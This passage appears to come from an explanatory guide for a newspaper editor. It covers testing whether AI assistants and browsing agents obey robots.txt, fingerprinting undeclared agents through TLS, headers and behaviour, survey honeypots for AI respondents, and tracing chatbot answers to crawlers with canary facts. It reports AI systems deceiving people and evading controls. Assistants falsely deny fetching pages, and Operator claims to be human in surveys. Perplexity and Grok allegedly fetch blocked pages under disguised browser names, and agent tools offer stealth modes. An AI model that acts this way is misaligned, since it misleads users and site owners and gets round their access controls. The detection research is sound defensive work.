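The secret URLs also helped the testers link disguised visits to the assistants behind them, because they had given each URL to only one assistant. Copilot's request came through Diffbot, a scraping company, and looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on Linux. Grok's requests came from 17 IP addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, and were labelled as coming from a Mac browser.

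Some assistants denied fetching pages that the log shows they fetched. Perplexity, for example, answered that it could not access a page that the server had just delivered to its fetcher. The log is better evidence of whether a page was fetched. Search Engine World also writes that every fetched page came back with its exact reference number, which can't be true of the pages that assistants denied reaching.

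An assistant can give a false denial without intending to. One program may fetch the page while another writes the answer, and if the text arrives too late or a filter removes it, the model has nothing to summarise. Either way, the editor can't find out whether the page was fetched just by asking the assistant. A correct reference number is much stronger evidence, because the model could not have guessed it.

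In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six browsing agents to one site with a restrictive robots.txt and another with no defences (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). All six entered both sites. Scrapy, a conventional scraping program, stopped at the restrictive file because it obeys robots.txt by default. But the agents may not have broken a rule that applied to them, because the researchers built the file from recommended lists of bots, and most of the agents browse with ordinary Chrome or a closely related browser.

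### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In 2025 some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still access their content, even though they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, with firewall rules. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, closed them to all bots in robots.txt, and added the same firewall blocks. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed information about their content.

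According to Cloudflare, when the firewall stopped Perplexity's declared bot, a visitor that looked like Chrome on a Mac requested the pages from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked that visitor too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer, which suggests the earlier details came from the pages.

The testers ran the same test on ChatGPT. It requested robots.txt and stopped. They then removed the ban and showed it a block page instead, and it stopped again. No other visitor followed up in either case. This makes it less likely that unrelated bots were visiting the new domains and confusing the results.

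Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said its screenshots showed no access to content, according to Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules*. Dwyer added that the bot was not Perplexity's. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that the company also argued Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's. Cloudflare had attributed 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day to Perplexity, while Perplexity put its use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 a day. If Perplexity is right, Cloudflare's figure was more than 60 times too high.

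This objection weakens the traffic estimate much more than it weakens the test. Cloudflare estimated the traffic from technical traits that other BrowserBase customers could share. In the test, Perplexity gave details of pages on domains that hardly anyone knew about. A company that sends even a few thousand requests a day through BrowserBase could easily have sent some of them to those domains.

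Perplexity also argued that its users start these fetches. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* notes that this reframes Cloudflare's main claim without disputing it. The defence is somewhat convincing for the robots.txt ban but less so for the firewall, because the site had already blocked Perplexity's declared bots. Continuing to fetch pages under a browser's name after that looks like evasion, whoever started the request.

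Cloudflare's test had weaknesses too. The company had a commercial interest in the result and didn't say how many domains or questions it used. A new domain is not completely secret, because public logs list new web certificates, though a random file name would not appear there. A unique reference number on each page would have made it much harder for Dwyer to dispute the screenshots. Reddit later used a test post in a similar way in its dispute with Perplexity.

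### How little a clean result proves

ChatGPT obeyed the ban when testers prompted it in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but TollBit's figures show that ChatGPT-User reached many sites that had disallowed it. Both findings can be true because an assistant can pass a few tests and still break the rule often.

If an assistant ignores the ban in a share *p* of cases, it passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean record, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

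| Tests without a violation | Highest rate still compatible | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity each passed Search Engine World's test only once, so any of them could still ignore such bans most of the time. To show that an assistant breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of cases, the editor would need about 300 independent tests with no violations. If the editor ran them all on one site in one afternoon, the assistant might use the same stored copy of robots.txt throughout, and the results would provide little more evidence than one test. Spreading the tests over different sites, days and prompts would make them more independent.

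A single violation proves that an assistant can break the rule, but not that it usually does. With 95% confidence, one forbidden fetch in one test rules out only violation rates below 5%. The nine assistants that failed may therefore differ widely in how often they ignore robots.txt.

### Other explanations for a result

An assistant that fetches a forbidden page an hour after the editor adds the rule may be using an old copy of robots.txt. To rule this out, the editor can publish the rule, wait two days, and then create the page. On a new domain like Cloudflare's, no older copy exists.

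Pasting the forbidden page's address into a chat also gives the provider its strongest argument that robots.txt doesn't apply, because the user chose the page. The editor could instead paste the address of a permitted page that links to the forbidden one, and ask a question that only the forbidden page answers. If the assistant follows the link, the provider's argument is weaker because the user didn't choose that page.

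False names matter most when anyone can find the trap page, and in that case the editor still has to check the visitor's IP address. A secret URL makes it much easier to link a visit to an assistant, especially if the visit comes within seconds of the prompt. Later visits are harder to interpret because the assistant's provider may have passed the URL to another company. The tester's own browser could also leak the URL, so Search Engine World's testers never opened the pages in a browser.

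An agent might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. People rarely ask for a summary of a page with a random name and little on it except a reference number, so such a request could reveal the test. A provider could also program its assistant to take special care on known test sites. The editor can reduce this risk by making the trap page look like any other article in the closed part of the archive.

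### Hidden questions in online surveys

Survey researchers use a similar method to find participants who let AI answer for them. They hide an instruction on the page where software can read it but people can't see it, then look for answers that follow it. Unlike a web trap, which catches visitors that disobey a rule, this kind of honeypot catches software that obeys a planted instruction. Ignoring hidden instructions is good protection against manipulation, but it also lets an agent escape this test.

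In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe hiding white text on a white page in one of their own studies. In their published examples, the text is an instruction to mention that hazelnut is a favourite ice cream flavour. Sixteen participants, or 1.6%, mentioned "hazelnut" in their answers. Only two of the sixteen also had a low score on reCAPTCHA v3, Google's automatic check for bots. The other fourteen may have pasted the question into a chatbot and otherwise taken the survey themselves.

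Some of the participants the honeypot caught may not have used AI. A browser's reader mode or an extension can reveal hidden text, and a conscientious participant might then follow the instruction, so Rilla and colleagues recommend testing the page in different browsers and display modes. The honeypot probably also missed some participants who did use AI, because several who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

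Browsing agents can avoid these traps by accident. *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (Martherus, Podkul and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's Operator completed a survey 100 times. One question asked for the highest number in a list, but the survey hid that number. Operator chose the highest visible number every time, apparently because it reads a page much as a person does. It also claimed to be human whenever the survey asked, although no prompt had told it to lie. The study had no human participants for comparison, so it could not measure false positives.

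Newer traps use questions that people find easy but AI models with vision get wrong. *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* reports that these questions caught 97.1% of 526 AI agents, compared with 2.3% for traditional methods. The questions also flagged 4.1% of 1,007 participants whom the researchers assumed to be human.

Whether a 4.1% error rate is acceptable depends on how many participants use AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. No survey participant in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used a browsing agent.

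Suppose 10,000 people take a survey and 1% of them use an AI agent. The trap would catch 97 of the 100 agents, but it would also flag about 406 of the 9,900 honest participants, so only 19% of the people flagged would have used AI. A researcher who withheld payment from everyone flagged would deny it to about four honest people for every agent caught. If 16% of participants used agents, 82% of the people flagged would have used AI.

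## Identifying the agent behind an undeclared visit

Suppose a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome opens 400 articles in the newspaper's archive one night. If the visitor was a historian with a subscription, nobody broke a rule, because robots.txt applies only to automated visitors. If it was an AI agent, the editor needs to know which company runs it. The newspaper's robots.txt closes the archive to two of OpenAI's bots but leaves it open to Anthropic's, so the requests could be a violation if they came from OpenAI but permitted if they came from Anthropic.

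A trap page with a secret address avoids this problem, because only one assistant received the address. For ordinary pages, the editor must infer the visitor from a *fingerprint*, a set of traits that distinguishes one kind of visitor from another regardless of the name the visitor gives. These traits come from several layers of a visit, and an ordinary log records only some of the traits.

| Layer | What the site can see | In an ordinary log? |
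|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name the visitor gives | Yes |
| Address | Whether it belongs to a provider's published range | Yes |
| ASN | The network behind the address | The editor can look it up |
| TLS | How the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection | Usually not |
| HTTP headers | Language, type of request and similar details | Only a few |
| Browser traits | Screen size, fonts, processor cores | No, a script on the page has to collect them |
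| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | No, a script on the page has to collect it |

An editor who wants evidence from the last four layers has to start collecting it before the visit, because nobody can recover it from an old log.

### Checking a name that a visitor gives

The editor can sometimes check whether a user-agent string is true by comparing the request's IP address with the ranges that providers publish for their bots. For example, the invented range 203.0.113.16/28 covers the 16 addresses ending in 16 to 31, so it would include 203.0.113.24, the address of the ChatGPT-User request in the newspaper's log. Providers change these lists, so the editor should save a dated copy with the log. For Applebot, the editor can use the pair of DNS lookups that Apple describes instead of a list.

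Neither check works for agents that don't name themselves. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that many browsing agents use a browser built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and send that browser's generic user-agent string. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, it also connects from the user's home network, and no provider can publish an IP address range that covers its customers' homes.

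One task can produce two visitors. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic agent that works inside the user's browser, they also saw requests from ClaudeBot arrive from Anthropic's servers. Perplexity's browser Comet was likewise accompanied by Perplexity-User. An editor could have verified the declared bots, but the visitors that clicked through the pages looked like people using an ordinary browser.

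### The network and the opening message

The ASN works best for agents that run in a provider's data centre. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always connected from one network, Cloudflare's, and 88% of its addresses belonged to hosting companies. The cloud versions of the agents Browser Use and Skyvern connected from 35 and 34 networks, and at most 2% of their addresses belonged to hosting companies. Most of the rest were home connections, so an editor who looked only for data centres would have noticed ChatGPT Agent and missed the other two.

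TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, reveals something about the visitor's software. Before encryption starts, the software sends an opening message that lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports. Different programs send different lists. JA4 is a widely used method for condensing this message into a short code. One common JA4 code starts with `t13d1516h2`, which can be read piece by piece:

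| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TCP, the older of two ways to carry web traffic |
| 13 | TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The message names the website's domain |
| 15 | 15 cipher suites |
| 16 | 16 extensions |
| h2 | The visitor asks for HTTP/2, a version of the web's request protocol |

The rest of the code is a compressed summary of the lists themselves, so two programs with equally long but different lists still get different codes.

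ChatGPT Agent's TLS fingerprint started with `t13d2812h2`, which shows that it offered 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions. No other tool tested by Fayolle and colleagues offered that combination, so the fingerprint alone was enough to recognise it. But agents that ran in Chrome on the researchers' computers mostly had the same fingerprints as people using Chrome there. This is because a TLS fingerprint identifies the program that opened the connection, which for these agents was Chrome.

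The details of a TLS connection sometimes depend more on the machine than on the agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that six agents fell into two groups by the order of their cipher suites. Chromium changes this order depending on whether the computer has special hardware for one type of encryption, so an agent could switch groups when its operator moves it to another server.

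### Headers and browser traits

Each request also carries headers, short lines of information for the server. Some indicate what the request is for, such as opening a page or loading an image. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of Browser Use's requests combined these headers in ways that no real browser would. In requests from AutoGen, an agent framework, one header usually identified the browser as Microsoft Edge, while another named a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window.

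The headers and TLS messages of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were almost identical. A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones) never identified Gemini correctly from either its headers or its TLS messages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three agents may share infrastructure. Another possible explanation is that the researchers ran them in similar browsers. When a developer uses Claude's or Gemini's computer-use model directly, the model chooses where to click, but the developer normally supplies the browser, so the headers and TLS messages come from the developer's setup.

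A script on the page can read further traits from the browser. Wang and colleagues derived 418 features from them. They found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues separately found the same two values, so the values probably came from the product rather than from one team's setup.

Browser traits were much less useful for identifying agents that ran on a user's computer. Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser all had the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac, because the fingerprint mainly described the Mac. None of the human participants shared a fingerprint with an agent, but they used their own computers. Wang and colleagues warn that a person and an agent could share a fingerprint in practice.

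### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

To study behaviour, Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Seven browsing agents made 1,000 visits each: ChatGPT Agent, the Atlas agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers also recorded 546 sessions by 56 students. Each agent and student had a separate version of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who made each visit. They then calculated 50 behavioural features.

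The agents entered text in very different ways. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted it into the page. Claude normally filled a whole field at once. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed individual keys, with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds. For text longer than 20 characters, Skyvern entered all but the last 20 at once and then typed those, so a 120-character comment would end with 20 keystrokes in under half a second. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when it reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

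The agents scrolled in jumps, while people scrolled more smoothly. Their mouse movements differed most clearly. A person's pointer passes through a series of positions on its way to a button, but the agents' pointers appeared at the button just before the agents clicked.

Kang and colleagues report mouse movement by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which seems to contradict this. But they measured the total length of the pointer's path, which includes jumps between buttons, and the two studies tested different Claude products. The studies disagree more clearly about Skyvern, which pressed almost no keys in Kang and colleagues' test. Someone who learned to recognise Skyvern from one study could have missed it in the other.

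### How well the classifiers did

Both teams, and Fayolle and colleagues, trained classifiers to identify which agent made a visit. Their scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). For Skyvern, for example, precision is the share of visits labelled Skyvern that were Skyvern's, and recall is the share of Skyvern's visits that were labelled Skyvern. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

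| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and network | 0.54 | – | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
| TLS | 0.42 | 0.74 | – |
| HTTP headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Browser traits | 0.93 | – | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | – | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| All layers in the study | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because each team tested different visitors. Fayolle and colleagues set up ten small websites, nine with some defence against bots, and recorded 1,383 visits by six web agents, several older tools and the researchers themselves. As the trap tests showed, none of the six agents followed robots.txt. The classifier identified the visitor correctly 99.3% of the time when it used every layer. Kang and colleagues ran each of their six agents 30 times and compared them with 30 people and three conventional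 crawlers.

The near-perfect scores are good evidence that these particular agents differed from one another, but much weaker evidence that the classifiers would recognise the newspaper's readers as human. Fayolle and colleagues' human baseline was 40 visits they made from two computers. Kang and colleagues' participants all used the researchers' laptop, so a classifier that recognised "humans" from TLS may only have recognised that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the visitor's machine and connection, the F1 score for humans on TLS fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

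Wang and colleagues had a better human sample. They set aside a fifth of their data for testing, including about 109 human sessions. Their classifier, using browser traits and behaviour together, mislabelled none of these human sessions, but by the 3/*n* rule from the trap tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. The uncertainty is larger if sessions by the same student appeared in both the training and the test data.

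A classifier's score also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues tested their behavioural classifier on a task it had not seen in training, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it above 0.93, but the agents ran on the same computers in training and testing, so most of that gain could disappear for an agent on a stranger's laptop. Kang and colleagues' classifier used data on which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the six agents in their test skipped the last page in every run. Part of the classifier's perfect score may therefore come from a habit specific to that sequence of pages.

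Many existing detectors have only two categories, human and bot. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four such detectors on 1,025 recorded sessions of Claude controlling Chrome. Three of them each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. After the researchers added a category for agents, the detectors they retrained missed none. But the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while Claude filled in forms and read pages, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

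Choudhary and colleagues also found that the telltale signs came from Playwright, the program that passed Claude's clicks to the browser, rather than from Claude's decisions. Developers also use Playwright for ordinary scripts, such as automated website tests. The study's data on conventional bots was simulated, so the study doesn't establish how well the method distinguishes AI agents from real scripts of this kind.

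### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also turned on the two AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free service and sent the seven agents to their site again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, while the researchers' classifier, FP-Agent, could detect all seven. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it was probably the one agent that had identified itself.

This comparison favours FP-Agent. The researchers trained it on these seven agents and this website, while Cloudflare's service has to work on millions of sites without blocking their readers. They also tested only the free version and didn't report how often Cloudflare's controls would have blocked a person. The result still matters to a small publisher that relies on the free controls, because browsing agents may have visited even if Cloudflare reports none.

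### Disguised agents

Some agents have a "stealth" setting to make them look more human. Fayolle and colleagues found that such settings often made agents easier to detect. Changing some of a browser's traits can create combinations that hardly any person's browser has. With its stealth mode on, Crawl4AI, a tool that collects web pages for AI models, reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in the web standard. Browser Use's stealth mode connected almost entirely from hosting companies' addresses with a bad reputation, but its normal cloud version did not.

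The finding covers only a few products in early 2026, and their developers can correct such mistakes. About six months after FP-Agent appeared, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reported that FP-Agent's published classifier labelled agents as human when they had been altered to imitate people. An inconsistent fingerprint is still good evidence of automation, but finding no inconsistency is only weak evidence that the visitor was a person.

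### Recognising the model behind an agent

A publisher may also want to know which AI model was making the decisions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models each carry out 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. All the models used the same *harness*, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks. A classifier given only the actions and their timing identified the model with an average F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. For the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, the classifier reached 0.96 on one set.

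Timing was the most useful clue. Models differed in how long they paused before acting and in how much those pauses varied. But the classifier needed many actions. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events and 0.72 after 100, so an agent that opens one article and leaves would give the editor very little evidence of which model was behind it.

The result also depended on the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on six models in one harness and tested it on the same models in another, F1 fell to 0.10–0.21, close to the 0.17 expected from guessing. Training on both harnesses restored it to 0.74–0.81. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, also reduced the score for the 14 models to below 0.30. To use this method, the editor would have to record each model in each common harness on the newspaper's own site. The editor would also need to know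 already that the visitor is an agent.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose the newspaper gets 10,000 visits, 100 of them by agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| People | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All visits | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of all visits correctly, but only 95 of the 194 visits it flagged (49%) were by agents because, as with the survey traps, people far outnumber agents. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag only 0.1% of people. None of the three studies had enough human sessions to distinguish a 0.1% error rate from a 1% one.

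A second flag may not settle whether a visitor is an agent, because the detector's errors probably fall on the same people repeatedly. If the errors were random, about one person in 10,000 would be flagged on two separate visits. But a reader who moves around a page with the keyboard produces no mouse movement, and one who uses dictation software may enter a whole sentence at once. These readers would look suspicious on every visit, and some of them use these tools because of a disability.

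The flags are more useful for estimating how many agents visit. If *N* is the number of visits and *F* the number of flags, the estimated number of agents is (*F* − 0.01*N*)/(0.95 − 0.01). With 10,000 visits and 194 flags, this gives (194 − 100)/0.94 = 100, which is correct even though the editor can't tell which flags are right. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of false flags. If the detector really flags 2% of people, it will raise 293 flags, and an editor who still assumes 1% will estimate 205 agents, about twice the true number.

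### New agents and new versions

The base-rate example assumes that the detector was trained on every kind of agent. Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent to classify each visitor as one of seven agents or a human, so it has no label for an eighth agent. It might label that agent as human, or as one of the seven, which would point the editor to the wrong company.

A classifier can instead be designed to flag a visitor that matches none of the models in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time. They scored how well the classifier separated known from unknown models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, which is better than chance but far too weak to support an accusation. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored only 0.38 on one set of shopping tasks when it was left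 out.

Fingerprints also go out of date. ChatGPT Agent's browser traits changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months. People's browsers change too, and two versions of Firefox in the same study had different TLS codes. An outdated detector could therefore start to flag readers who have just updated their browsers. An editor who wants to use a fingerprint as evidence should record which version of the detector produced the match and test the suspected agent on the site at about the same time.

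### The cost to human visitors

To find 100 agents by their behaviour, the newspaper would have to record how the other 9,900 visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. These habits can identify individual people. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of more than 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, which found that users lose 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session.

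To protect their participants, Wang and colleagues scrambled the students' addresses before storing them, and Kang and colleagues had participants use the researchers' laptop so that the server would not log their home addresses. The human network data from Kang's study therefore describes only one machine.

A site can better protect visitors' privacy by keeping less data. In Choudhary and colleagues' data, two numbers per session were enough to find every agent: how often the mouse produced an event, and what share of clicks came without any movement beforehand. Fewer than 1% of the sessions labelled as agents were not agents. A newspaper could calculate both numbers in the reader's browser without storing what anyone typed. This result is probably too optimistic for a news site, because the agents were compared with people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas many news readers hardly touch the mouse.

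### From a product to its operator

Even a correct fingerprint usually identifies a product, whose developer may have had nothing to do with the visit. Anyone can download Browser Use. Suppose a market research firm runs it with a Claude model on a rented server to copy the newspaper's archive. The headers might reveal Browser Use, the pattern of actions might suggest Claude, and the ASN would lead to the hosting company. None of these would identify the research firm, which chose the task. The editor would need account records from the hosting company or Anthropic to find the firm.

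Perplexity relied on this gap in its dispute with Cloudflare, arguing that the disguised requests came from BrowserBase, whose cloud browsers many companies use. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, according to Fayolle and colleagues. The editor could use the signature to confirm that OpenAI's agent had visited, but would still not know which customer had sent it.

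## Marked content that reappears in AI answers

A fingerprint can help the editor work out who fetched an article, but not where the article went afterward. Suppose Googlebot is the only crawler logged as opening the newspaper's story about the 1998 flood, but another company's chatbot retells it. The editor wants to know whose copy the chatbot used.

In May 2026, Seiden and colleagues published a way to trace which website visitors supply content to chatbots. Their websites gave each visitor a different version of the facts. The researchers later asked chatbots about the sites, and the version in an answer showed which visitor had supplied it. The method works without help from AI companies, even if the visitor hides its name.

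### A different home town for each crawler

Imagine a website about a painter who doesn't exist. Each visitor receives the same page with different canaries filled in:

| Visitor | Home town | Art school |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Harwick | Ellery College |
| PerplexityBot | Dunmere | Marlow Institute |
| A visitor that looks like Chrome | Ostley | Tarrant School |

Someone then asks a chatbot where the painter grew up and studied. If it answers "Harwick" and "Ellery College", its information probably came from the copy Googlebot collected, even if the provider has never mentioned using Google.

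Seiden and colleagues carried out the test in five steps:

1. They bought 20 domains and put a small website on each, about invented people and companies. Each site had ten gaps for canaries, such as a home town, a parent's name or a drink's flavour.
2. They submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, and placed hidden links to them on four other websites so that crawlers would find them.
3. When a visitor arrived, the server checked its user-agent string and ASN. A new combination received a new set of canaries, and a known one received the same set as before.
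4. After two months, in March and April 2026, they asked 22 chatbots about every site. The prompt described the person or company without giving away any canary, and asked one question for each gap. A second prompt in the same chat asked whether the chatbot could find other versions of the site, to draw out copies from a second crawler.
5. They searched the answers for canaries and looked up which visitor had received each one.

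The sites averaged 592 visitors each by this definition, which is fairly coarse. Two people with the same version of Chrome and the same internet provider would count as one visitor, and so would a disguised crawler that used that provider.

One crawler can also look like several. Googlebot's user-agent string includes a Chrome version number, and when that number rose from 144 to 145, the sites treated Googlebot as a new visitor and gave it a new set of canary facts. Gemini later repeated facts from both sets. An editor could deliberately change the canaries every month to learn when a crawler collected its copy.

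### Why one canary is not enough

Chatbots sometimes invent an answer, and an invented town could happen to match a canary. The smallest pool from which the researchers drew canaries had 4,761 possible values. If a chatbot picks one of these at random, it has only a 0.02% chance of matching one particular visitor. But a match with any of the 592 visitors would look like a discovery, and the chance of that is

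1 − (1 − 1/4761)^592 ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

Two invented values are much less likely to match the same visitor. The chance is about 592 × (1/4761)², or 0.003%.

The risk of a chance match grows with the number of invented answers. If a chatbot invented all ten values for a site, at least one would match some visitor about 71% of the time. Ten values make 45 pairs, so two would match the same visitor about 0.12% of the time.

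These figures assume that every value is equally likely, that the chatbot invents each one independently, and that every canary comes from the smallest pool. The last assumption makes the risk look too high, because most pools were larger. The first may make it look too low, because a chatbot that invents a first name is more likely to choose "John" than something rare, and the researchers' software did serve "John" to two visitors on one site. Seiden and colleagues put the chance of a coincidence at about one in a thousand for one canary and one in a million for two, but those estimates cover only one of the hundreds of visitors.

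The matching rule reports a match between a chatbot and a visitor if *T* ≥ 2 and *W* ≥ 1, where *T* is the number of that visitor's canaries in the chatbot's answers and *W* is the number of websites whose answers contained any. The second condition has no effect at these settings, because *T* ≥ 2 already implies *W* ≥ 1. Two canaries from two different sites also count as a match, which gives a chatbot that invents many answers more chances to match by accident. Requiring two canaries from the same site would make accidental matches less likely.

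The researchers also discarded canaries that more than one visitor had received, canaries contained in longer ones (such as "Port" in "West Port"), and matches on numbers. In the first round, these three filters removed 927 of the 2,325 canaries found, and the two-canary rule removed one more. Most of the reported matches are based on far more than two canaries. ChatGPT, for example, repeated 68 canaries that OpenAI's search crawler had received across 11 sites. The two weakest matches, both for Upstage's chatbot Solar, are based on two canaries each.

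Longer canaries would nearly remove the problem. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) marked their test pages with codes of 12 hexadecimal characters, which allow about 281 trillion values. However, a chatbot is unlikely to mention such a code unless someone asks for it, whereas a home town fits naturally into an answer about a painter. The code also makes the page look like a test.

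### Which crawlers supplied the chatbots

Seiden and colleagues traced 18 of the 22 chatbots to at least one visitor. The other four, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, often replied that they could find no such person or company, but their crawlers may still have collected the pages.

| Whose version the chatbot repeated | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| A crawler that its own provider declares | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Gemini, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity |
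| Google's search crawler, for a chatbot from another company | Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3 |
| Brave's search crawler | Claude, Venice, Vibe |
| A visitor that looked like an ordinary browser | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

Nine chatbots therefore repeated text that another company's search engine had collected. Copilot and Gemini drew on search crawlers too, but these belong to their own providers, Microsoft and Google. (The study's summary says ten chatbots returned content from the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, although its detailed results show eleven.)

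An impostor using Googlebot's name could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers checked which networks had received the canaries. All the Googlebot canaries had gone to Google's own network. Brave doesn't publish its network number, so the researchers looked up their sites on Brave Search, and the results contained canaries they had served to the same network. An editor can also use this check, because a search engine's results may show which version of an article the engine holds.

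Claude's use of Brave was already public, but the researchers found no public documentation of Google's copies reaching any of the six chatbots in the second row. The canaries show that the text reached them, but not how. A provider could have a contract with Google or buy results from a company that copies them. SerpApi sells copied Google results to customers including Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Reddit has sued both SerpApi and Perplexity over this practice (Masnick, *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, 2026).

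The number of canaries an AI system repeats suggests how much of a site's text it received. Perplexity repeated between six and seven canaries per site that had been served to its own crawler, but only about 1.5 per site that had been served to Googlebot. The lower number would fit the short excerpts on a search results page, and PPC Land reports that some AI systems take titles, addresses and excerpts from search results without opening the page. Qwen repeated about five Googlebot canaries per site, so it probably received longer passages.

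A visitor that appears in an editor's log only as "Chrome" may be collecting content for an AI system. Kimi repeated facts that the sites had served to visitors using the names of eight browsers and apps, including Edge, QQBrowser and WeChat. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi rotates through a list of names, possibly to avoid detection. For Grok, they traced 129 canaries on 19 sites to a single user-agent string, Chrome on a Mac.

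Like Search Engine World in its trap test, Chen and colleagues independently found the same disguise. They gave each AI service page addresses containing its own tag, so they could recognise a request from xAI, Grok's provider, whatever name the request carried. Between September and November 2026, xAI's requests were labelled as coming from Safari or Chrome on a Mac. They arrived from about 1,260 networks, with a median of six requests per question.

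Behaviour like this would complicate a test with visitor-specific canaries. If the six requests came from six networks, the site would serve six versions of the facts for one question, and the answer could mix them. The editor would then have to look for a pattern across visitors, such as several different canaries in Grok's answers that the site had served to the same browser name within a few seconds.

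### What happened when the sites closed

Seiden and colleagues then tested whether a site owner could withdraw content that crawlers had already collected. They took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that banned every crawler from every page. They questioned the chatbots again one week and two weeks later.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots returned content from both groups of sites: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, ERNIE, Gemini, Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Venice and Vibe. The week-by-week results suggest that Solar did too. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, was the only chatbot the researchers reported as no longer returning content from either group. It began returning it again after the sites reopened.

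The study's counts also show how much content persisted. The figures below are the numbers of canaries per site across all the chatbots, excluding canaries the researchers discarded.

| | Sites taken offline | Sites with a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change (all 20 sites) | 70 | 70 |
| After one week | 46 | 74 |
| After two weeks | 28 | 65 |
| Two weeks after reopening | 71 | 79 |

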